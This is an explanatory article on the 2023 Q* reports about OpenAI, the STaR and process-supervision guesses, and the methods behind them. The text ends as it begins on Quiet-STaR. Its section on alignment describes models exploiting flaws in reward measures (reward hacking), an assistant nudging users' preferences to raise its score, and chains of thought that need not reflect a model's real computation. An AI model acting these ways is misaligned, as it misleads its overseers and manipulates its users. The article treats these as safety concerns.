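# Did OpenAI's Q* build on STaR and process reward models? The guesses of 2023 and what o1 later showed

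## What was reported about Q* in November 2023

Q* (pronounced "Q-star") was an OpenAI research project. It became public on 22 November 2023 through two news stories, one in The Information and the other from Reuters, titled *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster*. Both reported that OpenAI had a model that could solve mathematical problems and that people inside the company thought this was important. They also linked Q* to the board's dismissal of the chief executive, Sam Altman, five days earlier. Altman had got his job back the night before the stories appeared.

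Neither outlet explained how Q* worked, so readers looked for an explanation in OpenAI's own publications and related research. Two guesses recur. One is that Q* grew out of process supervision, which gives a model feedback on each step of its reasoning. The other is that it grew out of STaR, which trains a model on its own successful reasoning. The reports of November 2023 cannot settle whether Q* built on either, because they contained only a name, a few results and some hints about technique. Anything more exact about the method was guesswork from published papers, at least until OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024.

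### Some terms

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word, and it writes by making such predictions repeatedly. The models of 2023 wrote fluently but often failed at calculations with several steps. In *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q\* project* (2023), an article for the newsletter Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee offered a reason. A model's training text contains 5 + 6 = 11 thousands of times but probably never contains ((5 + 6 − 3 − 3 − 1)/2 + 3 + 7)/3 + 4, and if the model has to produce that result in one go, it is more likely to get it wrong. In January 2022, researchers at Google reported that models do better when the prompt leads them to write out the steps first. These written steps are called a chain of thought. The model uses them as scratch paper, so once it has written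 down 11, the next step is only 11 − 3.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something and receives a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a top-ranked Go player in 2016, played against itself and learned from whether it won or lost, which the rules of Go determine. There are no such simple rules for scoring a page of reasoning, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to score it. In its early work on mathematics, OpenAI called much the same thing a "verifier".

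Test-time compute is the computation a system uses while answering a question, rather than during training. One way to use more of it is to make more attempts. In 2021 OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and a method for solving them: a language model wrote 100 solutions to a problem, a verifier rated each one, and the system returned the highest-rated one. *Q\* - Clues to the Puzzle?* (2023), a video from the YouTube channel AI Explained, discusses the result. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and a verifier slightly outperformed a model with 175 billion parameters that had extra training on such problems but no verifier. Sampling and checking solutions at test time improved performance about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

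Mathematics suits this kind of work because many problems have one right answer, which a computer can compare with an answer key. That gives reinforcement learning a reward that is easy to compute and gives researchers a score that needs no human judgement. If a person had to mark every attempt, Lee argued in Understanding AI, training would be unlikely to reach a useful scale. However, the check covers only the final answer, and OpenAI's 2021 verifier sometimes gave high scores to solutions that reached the right number by faulty reasoning. Reuters also reported a broader hope among AI researchers that a model able to reason its way to correct answers in mathematics could go on to do so in scientific research. That hope had not been realised in 2023, but it explains much of the excitement over what looked like school-level mathematics.

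### The Reuters story

Reuters opened its report with a claim from two people familiar with the matter that several staff researchers had written to the board before the dismissal to warn of a discovery that could threaten humanity. Reuters had not seen the letter, and the researchers who wrote it did not answer requests for comment. The sources did not specify which dangers the letter raised. They described it as one item in a longer list of the board's grievances, which included a worry that OpenAI was selling advances before it understood their consequences.

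Reuters had one source for confirmation from inside the company, and the wording of this part changed as the story was revised. A forum post from that time, *Possible OpenAI's Q\* breakthrough and DeepMind's AlphaGo-type systems plus LLMs*, reproduces what seems to be the earliest text. It has Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, telling employees that a letter about Q* "precipitated the board's actions". In a version by Tong, Dastin and Hu (2023), with the same headline, Murati mentions Q* to employees and tells them that the board had received a letter before the weekend's events. The later text refers to an internal message in which OpenAI acknowledged the project and the letter. By then a spokesperson had replied that Murati's message alerted staff to certain media stories and did not comment on their accuracy. Within a day or two, Reuters had therefore dropped the claim that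 the letter led to the board's actions, which would have been the most damaging part. The remaining account relied on one person's description of a message that OpenAI described differently.

The claims about what Q* could do also seem to come from one person, who spoke to Reuters anonymously because they were not authorized to speak for the company. This person said some at OpenAI thought Q* could be a breakthrough toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that outdo humans at most economically valuable work. According to the source, the model could solve certain mathematical problems "given vast computing resources". It did math only at a grade-school level, but it did so well on such tests that researchers had become very optimistic about its future. Reuters said it could not independently verify these capabilities.

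The phrase about vast resources in the Reuters story could refer to training or to the computing the model used on each answer, and the two readings suggest rather different methods. The importance of the mathematical result is also unclear, because grade-school problems were not new ground for OpenAI. Six months earlier, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at the company had reported in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision* that their model scored 78% on a representative part of MATH, a considerably harder set of problems. Taken at face value, the result that Reuters described was weaker than this one. If OpenAI's researchers really were excited, the more likely reason is something about how Q* reached its answers, how small the model was, or how fast it improved with more computing. The story contains no benchmark, score or model size that would help to choose among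 these.

Multiple sources also confirmed to Reuters that OpenAI had an "AI scientist" team, formed by merging two earlier groups, "Code Gen" and "Math Gen". One source said the team was working to make existing models reason better and, eventually, do science. Reuters did not report that this team had built Q*. But the mention of Math Gen helped people guess at the method, because Altman had once named the group in a tweet praising its process supervision result, and looking up the name led them to OpenAI's papers on verifiers.

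### The Information's report

The Information reported more about the technique. Its article was behind a paywall, and many people knew it through summaries. The AI Explained video *Q\* - Clues to the Puzzle?* is one of the fuller ones. According to the video, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a member of the board that dismissed Altman, had led a technical breakthrough, and two "top researchers", whom the video does not name, then built Q* on top of his method. In the months after the breakthrough, Sutskever developed reservations about the technology, and in July 2023 he formed a team to work on controlling very capable AI. If that order of events is right, the underlying advance was at least several months old when the news broke.

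The report also described GPT-Zero, an earlier project under Sutskever on getting language models to solve problems that need reasoning, such as those in mathematics and science. The team hypothesized that a model given more time and computing power to respond might arrive at new academic results. The techniques it tried included test-time computation, and Łukasz Kaiser, a co-author of the 2021 verifier paper, had a key role. The mention of test-time computation is the most specific technical clue in either report, but it concerned GPT-Zero. Applying it to Q* requires inferring that the two researchers built on the method GPT-Zero had explored. That inference is natural and would make sense of the "vast computing resources" in the Reuters report.

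A person with knowledge of the work also said the breakthrough had let OpenAI get around the shortage of high-quality training data, a major obstacle to developing the next generation of models. The report did not explain how. The claim is consistent with STaR, in which a model writes some of its own training examples. *Q\* - Clues to the Puzzle?* instead interpreted it as a sign that OpenAI had learned to get more out of the data it already had.

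The Information made a narrower claim about what Q* could do than the letter reported by Reuters. Writing in The Information the following week, Stephanie Palazzolo called its article "a tad more circumspect" than the Reuters report and restated its central point, that senior researchers had built a model that solved mathematical problems it had not seen before. Success on unfamiliar problems is better evidence of reasoning, because a language model's training text contains many worked problems and a correct answer may be just recall. Other outlets were less careful. TechRadar's *OpenAI's reported 'superintelligence' breakthrough is so big it nearly destroyed the company* opened by suggesting that OpenAI had quite possibly solved superintelligence.

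The two reports agree on the name, the mathematics and the excitement among staff. This agreement is some evidence that they are accurate, though perhaps weaker than it seems, because outsiders cannot tell whether the two outlets spoke to different people.

### The denials, and the reasons for the firing

OpenAI first responded publicly in a statement to The Verge about Murati's message, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2023): "Mira told employees what the media reports were about but she did not comment ..." The statement left open whether Q* existed and whether it could do what Reuters's source described, though some readers took it as a refutation of the whole affair. OpenAI separately denied that a letter about safety had led to Altman's dismissal.

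A source told The Verge's Alex Heath that the board had not received the letter, although Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI 'Breakthrough'* pointed out that this was one source against Reuters's two. A week later, two people familiar with the board's thinking told the news site The Messenger that the directors had received no such letter and that it was unclear whether anyone had ever written one, according to AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023). That left roughly equal numbers of anonymous sources on each side. People close to the board would presumably know what it had received, which is some reason to prefer their account on that point, but they would be less likely to know what researchers had drafted among themselves.

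Altman came closest to confirming the project when The Verge asked him about Q* after his return to OpenAI. He answered, "No particular comment on that unfortunate leak", and went on to speak generally about rapid progress and safety. People do not usually call a pure invention a leak, so the answer is fair evidence that something true had got out, but Altman did not indicate which part of the reporting was true. BGR's *Did Sam Altman Just Confirm OpenAI's Q\* AI Breakthrough?* goes too far in reading it as a sign that the concerns in the letter were real. In the same interview, Murati said that the dismissal had nothing to do with AI safety. Commentators also seized on a remark Altman made at a summit in San Francisco the day before he was fired. He said that within the last couple of weeks he had been in the room as OpenAI pushed back "the veil of ignorance". Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI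 staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, thought that this might refer to Q*. The dates fit poorly if The Information was right that the breakthrough came before July, though a later result from the same line of work could have prompted the remark.

Later accounts of the firing give Q* little or no part in it. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, and found that it did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Neither Q* nor a staff letter appears in the summary. One might discount the review somewhat because OpenAI's own board commissioned it, but Helen Toner, a director who had voted to remove Altman and a critic of the new board's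 conclusions, also rejected the idea that a technical advance had frightened the directors. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that she instead blamed years of withheld information and, at times, "outright lying to the board". *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives two examples: Altman told the board that a safety committee had approved three enhancements to GPT-4 when it had approved one, and the directors were surprised to learn that he personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. The directors did give some thought to safety. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises a 2025 article in The Atlantic in which Sutskever tells three board members that Altman should not be the one with a "finger on the button for AGI". Sutskever could have reached that judgement about Altman's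 fitness to oversee AGI with or without Q*.

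## The two published methods: STaR and process supervision

Researchers at OpenAI, Stanford, Google and DeepMind published the work behind both guesses between October 2021 and May 2023. All of it uses the fact that a language model writes different solutions when given the same problem many times, and some may be right even when most are wrong. The methods differ in how they identify a good solution and how they use it.

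### OpenAI's verifiers

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. The results, which were the starting point for their work on verifiers, were discouraging. If the trend across sizes continued, a model would need about 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems, more than 50,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3. One reason is that these models write a solution one fragment at a time and have no mechanism for correcting mistakes, so they rarely recover from an early one.

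The researchers therefore trained a second model, the verifier, to check the solutions of the first, the generator. They first fine-tuned the generator for only two passes through the training problems, because with more training its solutions became too similar to one another. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and each solution was labelled correct if it reached the right final answer. The verifier learned from these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. This is the system whose gain roughly equalled that of a model 30 times larger. According to OpenAI's announcement, it scored 55% on problems where a small sample of children aged nine to twelve scored 60%.

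With models of 6 billion parameters, however, accuracy rose only until the generator was writing about 400 solutions per problem, and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues thought that a larger set of solutions was more likely to contain a wrong one that fooled the verifier. If so, the verifier's reliability limits the benefit of extra test-time compute, which is a good reason to look for better verifiers.

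The verifier gave a score after every token (a word or fragment of a word), and the researchers likened these scores to a value function, which estimates the expected reward from a given position in reinforcement learning. Scoring every token eventually worked better than scoring only the finished solution, perhaps because it trained the verifier to evaluate the reasoning throughout. But every token in a solution had the same label, based on the final answer, so the verifier could still learn to accept faulty reasoning.

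### STaR: learning from one's own successes

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, put the answer key to a different use: it decided which of a model's own solutions the model would learn from. The name is short for Self-Taught Reasoner, and the paper appeared in March 2022. The authors, at Stanford and Google Research, wanted to train models on chains of thought, but these are expensive for people to write. Questions with bare answers are much easier to find. STaR starts from such questions and has the model write the missing reasoning, in a loop:

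1. Put a few worked examples (ten, say) in the prompt, each with a chain of thought, and have the model answer every question in the dataset in the same style. This is few-shot prompting.
2. Keep the chains of thought that end in the right answer and discard the others.
3. For each question the model got wrong, supply the right answer as a hint and ask again for a chain of thought. Keep it if it now ends in that answer. The authors call this "rationalization".
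4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept, leaving the hints out.
5. Generate new chains of thought with the fine-tuned model, and repeat until accuracy stops improving.

Each round of fine-tuning starts again from the original model, because continually training one model could make it overfit, or learn the quirks of its examples. Without the hints, the loop would stall, because questions the model never gets right contribute nothing to its training. In one of the paper's prompts, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" is marked as correct. The chain of thought then works backwards from that answer, with the reason that it should be a place for groceries before checkout. The training example omits the hint, so the model learns as if it had found the reasoning unaided.

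Zelikman and colleagues also showed that the loop approximates a standard form of reinforcement learning, the policy gradient. Let xᵢ be a question and yᵢ its right answer, and let r̂ᵢ and ŷᵢ be the chain of thought and the answer that the model produces. The reward, 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ), is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. The expected total reward over the dataset is

J = Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) ]

and its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises J fastest, is

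∇J = Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) · ∇ log p(ŷᵢ, r̂ᵢ | xᵢ) ]

where p is the probability that the model gives to that chain of thought and answer. Each sample makes the model more likely to write the same text again, in proportion to its reward. A wrong answer has a reward of 0 and drops out of the sum, which leaves ordinary training on the successful solutions. STaR departs from the exact gradient in two ways: it takes the model's most likely solution instead of a random sample, and it makes several updates on the same batch. The reward also applies to the chain of thought as a whole, so a bad step in a successful solution gets as much reinforcement as a good one.

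The STaR paper cites expert iteration as its inspiration. In that method, an "apprentice" plays against itself, then learns by imitation with feedback from a slower "expert". In STaR, the answer key replaces the expert.

The STaR paper tested its method on GPT-J, a publicly available model with 6 billion parameters. The tasks were adding two numbers of up to five digits each, CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and GSM8K.

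| Task | GPT-J with worked examples in the prompt only | GPT-J after fine-tuning on bare answers | GPT-J with STaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | under 1% from two digits up | 76.3% | 89.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 36.6% | 60.0% | 72.5% |
| GSM8K | 3.1% | 5.8% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR brought GPT-J almost level with the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times its size. Without the hints, GPT-J reached only 68.8%. The hints made little difference on GSM8K, where GPT-J solved 10.1% of the problems without them and 10.7% with them. Anyone who thought that Q* came from STaR therefore had to assume that the method would do far better with a stronger model.

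There was already some evidence that it would. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues ran STaR without the hints, which they called "Final-Answer RL", on a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Measured by majority vote over 96 solutions per problem, the model's error rate on GSM8K fell from 41.5% to 23.5%.

The DeepMind team also measured how often bad reasoning got past the filter. Human raters checked the steps of solutions that had reached the right answer. After STaR-style training, 19.8% of these solutions contained at least one mistake, compared with 11.4% when the model had learned from human-written solutions. The two models gave wrong final answers about equally often. The raters did not agree closely (the 19.8% becomes 7.9% if both had to see an error and 31.7% if one was enough), so the direction of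 the difference is more credible than its size. In a problem about how many face masks a man uses every two days, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct answer of 12.

Zelikman and colleagues had also seen that a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. On a question with five options, a model that guesses will be right about one time in five, whatever it writes beforehand. In one of their examples, the model correctly concludes that a small dog is barking up a tree, but the reason it gives is that squirrels are not small dogs. Questions with only two options let through even more bad reasoning, and they left open how to filter it out. Making the model's output more random, to collect more right answers, made things worse because more of those answers came with bad reasoning. The starting model also has to do better than chance, and the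 method could not get started with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even on arithmetic. They also could not guarantee that a chain of thought reflected how the model had reached its answer, since the model might settle on an answer first and then write a justification.

### Let's Verify Step by Step

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), OpenAI's next paper on the subject, compared two kinds of reward model. An outcome reward model (ORM), essentially the verifier of 2021, learns from whether the final answer is right. A process reward model (PRM) deals with bad reasoning by learning from a label on each step.

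Lightman and colleagues had no simple way to automate the checking of steps, so they paid people to mark each step in solutions written by a version of GPT-4. They ended up recruiting PhD students in mathematics and physics for this. The labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was acceptable but did not advance the solution, and negative otherwise. In nearly all of the data, labelling stopped at the first negative step. OpenAI released the resulting dataset, PRM800K, which has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students.

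Because labels were so expensive and obvious mistakes add little to a reward model's training, the team mostly showed labellers "convincing wrong-answer solutions", which the current PRM rated highly despite their wrong final answers. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these solutions. In a smaller simulation, this kind of selection, called active learning, was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions at random. The team collected most of the data in ten rounds and retrained the PRM between them. The benefit of retraining is less certain, because when the team tried it in the simulation, the process was unstable and the resulting reward models were no better.

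To rank whole solutions, the PRM needs one number for each. If it gives the steps of a solution the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ of being correct, the score is their product:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A solution's score is the product of its step probabilities, which represents the probability that every step is correct. A single doubtful step therefore lowers the whole score, and long solutions are slightly penalized. Using the lowest step probability instead of the product made little difference (77.6% of problems solved, compared with 78.2%).

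In the main test, called best-of-N, the generator wrote N solutions to a problem, the reward model picked one, and a program checked its final answer. The team used 500 MATH problems that it had kept out of training, with N as high as 1,860. At that maximum, the PRM scored 78.2%, the ORM scored 72.4%, and a majority vote, which takes the most common answer without using a reward model, scored 69.6%, according to the conference version of the paper (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024). So GPT-4 with enough attempts accounted for most of the score, and the PRM added nearly nine points. The PRM's lead grew as N increased. On the easiest problems, the ORM lost some accuracy with more solutions, much as the 2021 verifier had, but the PRM did not.

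The comparison is not quite fair, as Lightman and colleagues acknowledge, because the two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions. They therefore repeated it with smaller models, using the large PRM in place of the human labellers. This time they trained the reward models on the same solutions and varied only whether the labels were for steps or for whole solutions. Step labels still gave better results, so the choice of training solutions probably doesn't explain the original result, though the labeller in this experiment was a model.

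Uesato and colleagues had found much less difference. When they used a reward model to choose among solutions to GSM8K problems, 14.1% of the final answers were wrong with a PRM and 14.8% with an ORM. Lightman and colleagues attributed the discrepancy mainly to scale. The DeepMind team had step labels for only 1,560 solutions, and OpenAI's smaller experiments also suggested that a little process supervision does about as well as a lot of outcome supervision. This seems plausible, although the harder problems in OpenAI's study may have mattered too.

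Lightman and colleagues did not try to improve the generator's reasoning. They used one fixed generator at each model size and described training it with reinforcement learning as a natural next step. They had first fine-tuned it once to put each step on a new line. They had the model solve training problems, kept the solutions with the right answer and trained on those. This was one round of STaR without the hints, although its purpose was only formatting. In a talk in July 2023, Lightman said it was an open question how to use the step labels to train models to write better solutions. He found it odd that these models could learn to recognise wrong steps yet kept writing them. The talk shows that OpenAI's mathematics team was thinking about this problem four months before the Q* reports, but not that it had solved it.

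### The argument from alignment

OpenAI also presented process supervision as a safety measure. Lightman and colleagues wrote in the announcement that it directly rewards a model for reasoning in a way that people approve of. Outcome supervision rewards whatever leads to a good result, including methods that people would reject if they saw them. In the worst case, a model learns to exploit flaws in how its trainers measure success. Feedback on each step is more precise and easier for people to scrutinise.

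The other half of the argument concerns incentives. Safety researchers speak of an "alignment tax" when a safer method makes a model less capable. Developers under pressure to release the most capable model may avoid such a method. In OpenAI's experiments, the method its researchers considered safer also solved more problems, so they said it had a negative alignment tax. They added that nobody knew whether this would hold outside mathematics.

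Uesato and colleagues had worked out the safety case in more detail. An assistant trained to maximise its users' overall satisfaction could raise its score by nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action when the assistant takes it, a later change in their preferences does not raise that action's score. This requires people to understand the task well enough to tell good steps from bad ones. Judging the steps in designing a computer chip would take detailed expert knowledge, whereas anyone can measure a chip's power consumption. The DeepMind team also warned that a model's written reasoning need not match its internal computation, in which case approving the steps would not mean approving how the model really works.

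The announcement overstates the case for safer training. The experiments showed that a PRM is better at choosing among solutions, but they did not use it to train a generator. A generator trained against the PRM might learn to exploit its mistakes. OpenAI published several wrong solutions that the PRM accepted, including one to a probability problem where a reasonable-looking sentence counts only half of the favourable cases.

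### One problem through both methods

An example illustrates the difference. A shop has 29 bags of rice and receives 17 more, and each bag weighs 7 kg. What is the total weight? The answer is 322 kg. Suppose a model writes the three solutions below. The step scores are made up for illustration.

| Solution | STaR's filter | Step scores | PRM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 + 17 = 46, then 46 × 7 = 322 | keeps it | 0.97, 0.96 | 0.93 |
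| 29 + 17 = 45, then 45 × 7 = 322 | keeps it | 0.10, 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 29 + 17 = 45, then 45 × 7 = 315 | discards it | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.09 |

The second solution contains two errors that cancel out, so STaR keeps it along with the sound one, and fine-tuning then makes the model slightly more likely to write 29 + 17 = 45. STaR discards the third solution, even though it has only one error. A good PRM should score the sound solution well above both. Best-of-N accuracy would only partly show this advantage, because checking only final answers would also count the solution with two errors as correct if the PRM chose it. OpenAI's 78% therefore measures right answers, and some of the reasoning behind them may have been wrong.

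STaR trains the generator on outcomes, while the PRM in *Let's Verify Step by Step* selects among finished solutions by their steps. The two can be combined by letting a PRM choose what the generator learns from, as Uesato and colleagues had already done in 2022. At each step, their model proposed 96 candidates and continued from the one the PRM rated best. They then fine-tuned the model on the resulting solutions and repeated the process. With the PRM also choosing among solutions at test time, 12.9% of final answers on GSM8K were wrong, and 3.8% of the solutions with right answers contained a faulty step. With an ORM, which scores only whole solutions, in both roles, the figures were 12.7% and 3.4%, so the step labels brought no visible benefit. This is probably because the ORM had also learned to judge steps. Its predictions agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but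 with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues warned that this might be peculiar to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers. Neither they nor OpenAI's team reported trying the combination with a model as strong as GPT-4 and hundreds of thousands of step labels.

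## How the guesses arose, from November 2023 to the Strawberry report

By May 2023 OpenAI had shown that a PRM could pick out good solutions, but it had not reported an experiment that trained a strong model against one. Several commentators guessed that Q* was that experiment. A commenter called georgejrjrjr (2023), writing under a forum post of 23 November, the day after the news stories, said the technique was probably the process supervision OpenAI had announced, but added that the whole story might be no more than good PR. The STaR guess had a different origin and a much weaker case.

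### Process supervision and tree search

*The Q\*, hypothesis* (Lambert, 2023), published in the newsletter Interconnects on 24 November, gave the fullest version of the first guess. Nathan Lambert proposed that OpenAI used a language model to write branching lines of reasoning, scored every step with a PRM, and then trained the model on the scored reasoning by offline reinforcement learning. Offline training uses a stored collection of examples, so the model does not have to write new ones as it learns. Such a collection needs accurate scores for tens of thousands of solutions, and Lambert thought that AI, rather than people, would label the steps.

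The branching comes from Tree of Thoughts, a method that researchers at Princeton and Google DeepMind published in May 2023. The model proposes several possible next steps, evaluates them, continues from the promising ones and backs up when a line fails. Lee, in Understanding AI, used a wedding seating plan to show why this might be necessary. Fifteen guests must sit at five tables of three, and some of them refuse to sit together. GPT-4 filled three tables without seating Henry, Margaret or Louise. No two of them would share a table, and only two tables remained. Lee wrote that no particular step was a mistake, which is not quite right, because GPT-4 had seated Grant with Ingrid against his wishes. But if it had put Kimmie in Ingrid's place, every choice would have obeyed the rules and it would have reached the same dead end. Checking each step for mistakes cannot prevent this, so the model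 has to undo some choices and try others.

Lambert reasoned that a search through language needs pieces to search over and a way to value each piece. In his design, Tree of Thoughts supplies the pieces, which are reasoning steps, and a PRM scores them. At the time, developers who trained chatbots on human preferences mostly gave each response a single score. Lambert expected step scores to be most useful in training, where branching would give the model more varied reasoning to learn from.

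The evidence was circumstantial. People in the field had been talking to Lambert privately about PRMs for six months. He had heard that OpenAI already used offline methods, and that at least one large AI company was building an enormous dataset with process supervision or something like it. Researchers had also tested Tree of Thoughts and PRMs on reasoning problems such as mathematics, the subject of the news reports. Lambert admitted that the engineering went well beyond his experience, and said the experiment would be fun even if it wasn't Q*.

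The presenter of the AI Explained video instead put the extra computing at test time, imagining an improved version of *Let's Verify Step by Step* that sampled far more solutions. In that paper, the PRM's accuracy was still rising at the largest number of samples, so the presenter thought a trillion samples might bring it close to 100%. A senior researcher at another leading laboratory told the presenter that the theory had "real legs", but the presenter acknowledged that it might be entirely wrong.

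Lee's version combined search and training. OpenAI's generator and verifier reminded him of the two networks in AlphaGo, one proposing promising moves and the other estimating who was winning. With Tree of Thoughts added, a language model might search through lines of reasoning much as AlphaGo searched through possible games, and ideally reinforcement learning would then improve it. Lee wrote that he had no inside sources, and he doubted that Q* was the crucial step towards AGI. He saw two obstacles. The first was the lack of an automatic way to check a model's reasoning, since OpenAI had still been paying people to label steps for its May paper. The second was that Tree of Thoughts removes failed branches from the text the model can see, so the model can't learn from them the way a person at a whiteboard learns from each failed attempt.

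Lambert assigned the "vast computing resources" in the Reuters story to labelling training data, whereas in the video the extra computing went into answering questions. The proposals share a verifier that judges steps, largely because this was OpenAI's latest published result in mathematics. That was a sensible place to look, but it is easy to find precursors to a breakthrough after the fact. In the discussion under *Possible OpenAI's Q\* breakthrough and DeepMind's AlphaGo-type systems plus LLMs*, one commenter recalled that once DeepMind had made AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, work, everyone could name a dozen papers that had supposedly made it obvious. The commenter argued that researchers already expected some form of search or self-play to work with language models, and that what mattered was the details, which had not leaked. Another commenter objected to the guessing itself, arguing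 that if Q* really did lead to AGI, outsiders who filled in the gaps would shorten the time OpenAI had to think about safety before others copied it. This commenter soon withdrew the complaint as futile because everybody was guessing.

### How well the clues hold up

The link between process supervision and the Math Gen team is well supported. In his July 2023 talk, Lightman said he worked on that team and presented *Let's Verify Step by Step* as its latest work on the subject. We can therefore infer from the clue that the process supervision researchers probably moved to the "AI scientist" team, but not whether that team built Q*.

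The AI Explained video also relied on shared authors. Sutskever, whom The Information credited with the original breakthrough, co-wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step*. The presenter considered Łukasz Kaiser's involvement arguably stronger evidence, because he believed Kaiser had co-written both that paper and OpenAI's 2021 verifier paper. In fact Kaiser co-wrote only the verifier paper. In a public talk, Kaiser described numbering the steps of a solution and checking each one separately, and he called the gains in mathematics "insane". He also expected more work on training models to produce chains of thought, which until then had depended mainly on prompts. That prediction fits STaR at least as well as it fits process supervision.

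The benchmarks do little to show which guess was right. Reuters's source was talking about grade-school mathematics, which is the level of GSM8K, not MATH. The presenter, however, took Reuters's phrase "acing such tests" to mean a score well above the 78% that OpenAI had already reported on MATH. Even a near-perfect score on GSM8K would not favour either guess, because researchers had tested both verifiers and STaR on it.

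A breakthrough some months before July 2023 would fall close to the publication of *Let's Verify Step by Step* in May and about a year after STaR, so the date rules out neither. But the date is hard to reconcile with Lee's reasoning that if OpenAI had found a way to automate solution checking, it must have done so in the few months since the May paper. Either The Information's chronology was wrong, OpenAI already had the method when the paper came out, or the breakthrough was something else.

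OpenAI's hiring of Noam Brown in the summer of 2023 also fed the guesses. Brown had developed the first AI to play poker at a superhuman level and, at Meta, another that played the negotiation game Diplomacy. When he joined OpenAI, he said he would try to make the methods behind such systems "truly general". These methods use a lot of computing on each decision. The Decoder connected them with a study of the board game Hex, in which computing during training and computing during play could replace each other almost one for one. Brown accepted that a general version might make answers 1,000 times slower and more expensive, but asked what people would pay for a new cancer drug. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, thought it likely that Q* was OpenAI's attempt at "planning" and that OpenAI had "pretty much hired Noam Brown to work on that".

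LeCun knew the field and had been at the same company as Brown, but he was inferring this from a job move. An advertisement that Brown posted in September for engineers to work on multi-step reasoning is better evidence. In it he cited the 78% on MATH and promised "even more ambitious" plans, so his group evidently saw the process supervision result as something to build on. It is unclear whether those plans were Q*. If The Information had its dates right, the original breakthrough came before Brown arrived, and he can only have worked on what followed.

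### The STaR guess and the name

The presenter of the AI Explained video conceded that process supervision did not explain the name Q*. To explain the star, the presenter cited Peter J. Liu, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who had observed that OpenAI seemed to have good numbers on GSM8K and that there was a "star" in the title of the STaR paper. Liu added that mathematics is a good testbed for a model that learns from its own better outputs, because a program can check most of the answers. If models also became reliable judges of their own work in other subjects, the same method might improve them there too. Liu, who worked for a competitor, said that he was speculating and did not claim to know anything about the project. The presenter called this part of the video "much more speculative and tenuous" than the rest. The report that OpenAI had got around a shortage of training data would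 have been a better argument for STaR than the name.

Most other readings of the name came from reinforcement learning, where a Q function estimates the total reward to expect after taking an action *a* in a state *s*. The optimal Q function, which textbooks also write Q*, assumes the best possible choices from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the state that follows, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Q-learning approaches this function by trial and error, and DeepMind used a version of it in 2013 to play Atari video games. In mathematics, the state could be the solution so far and the action could be the next step. The Q function would then estimate the chance that a solution ends up right if it continues with that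 step, which is not far from what OpenAI's verifiers already did.

A second reading added A*, a standard algorithm for finding the cheapest path to a goal. Among the points n that it has reached but not yet explored further, A* continues from the one with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of getting to n and h(n) is an estimate of the cost still to come. A learned Q function could supply the estimate. Lambert had first floated this combination as a "tin hat theory", and WIRED mentioned it as a suggestion that others had made, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *Q\* = Q + A\* ?* (2023). One forum commenter even found a published algorithm called "Q* search" that combined the two. Lambert rejected the simpler reading, in which the name just means the optimal Q function, because he thought it too silly for a real leak. It seems no sillier than a pun on two algorithms.

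The name fits so many readings that it is weak evidence for any of them. A star is ordinary notation in several fields; Language Log cites Σ*, the set of all strings over an alphabet. A project's name also need not describe its method. Lambert himself alluded to codenames taken from *Dune*, and nobody takes "Strawberry" to describe an algorithm. If the name favours any reading, it is probably reinforcement learning in general, since the optimal Q function accounts for both the Q and the star, while STaR accounts only for the star.

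### Quiet-STaR

In March 2024 a new paper seemed to supply the missing Q. Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, extended STaR from questions with known answers to ordinary text. Writers leave much of their reasoning unstated, for example between the lines of a proof, and a model that can fill it in should be better at predicting what comes next. The text itself can therefore do the job of STaR's answer key. Training works as follows:

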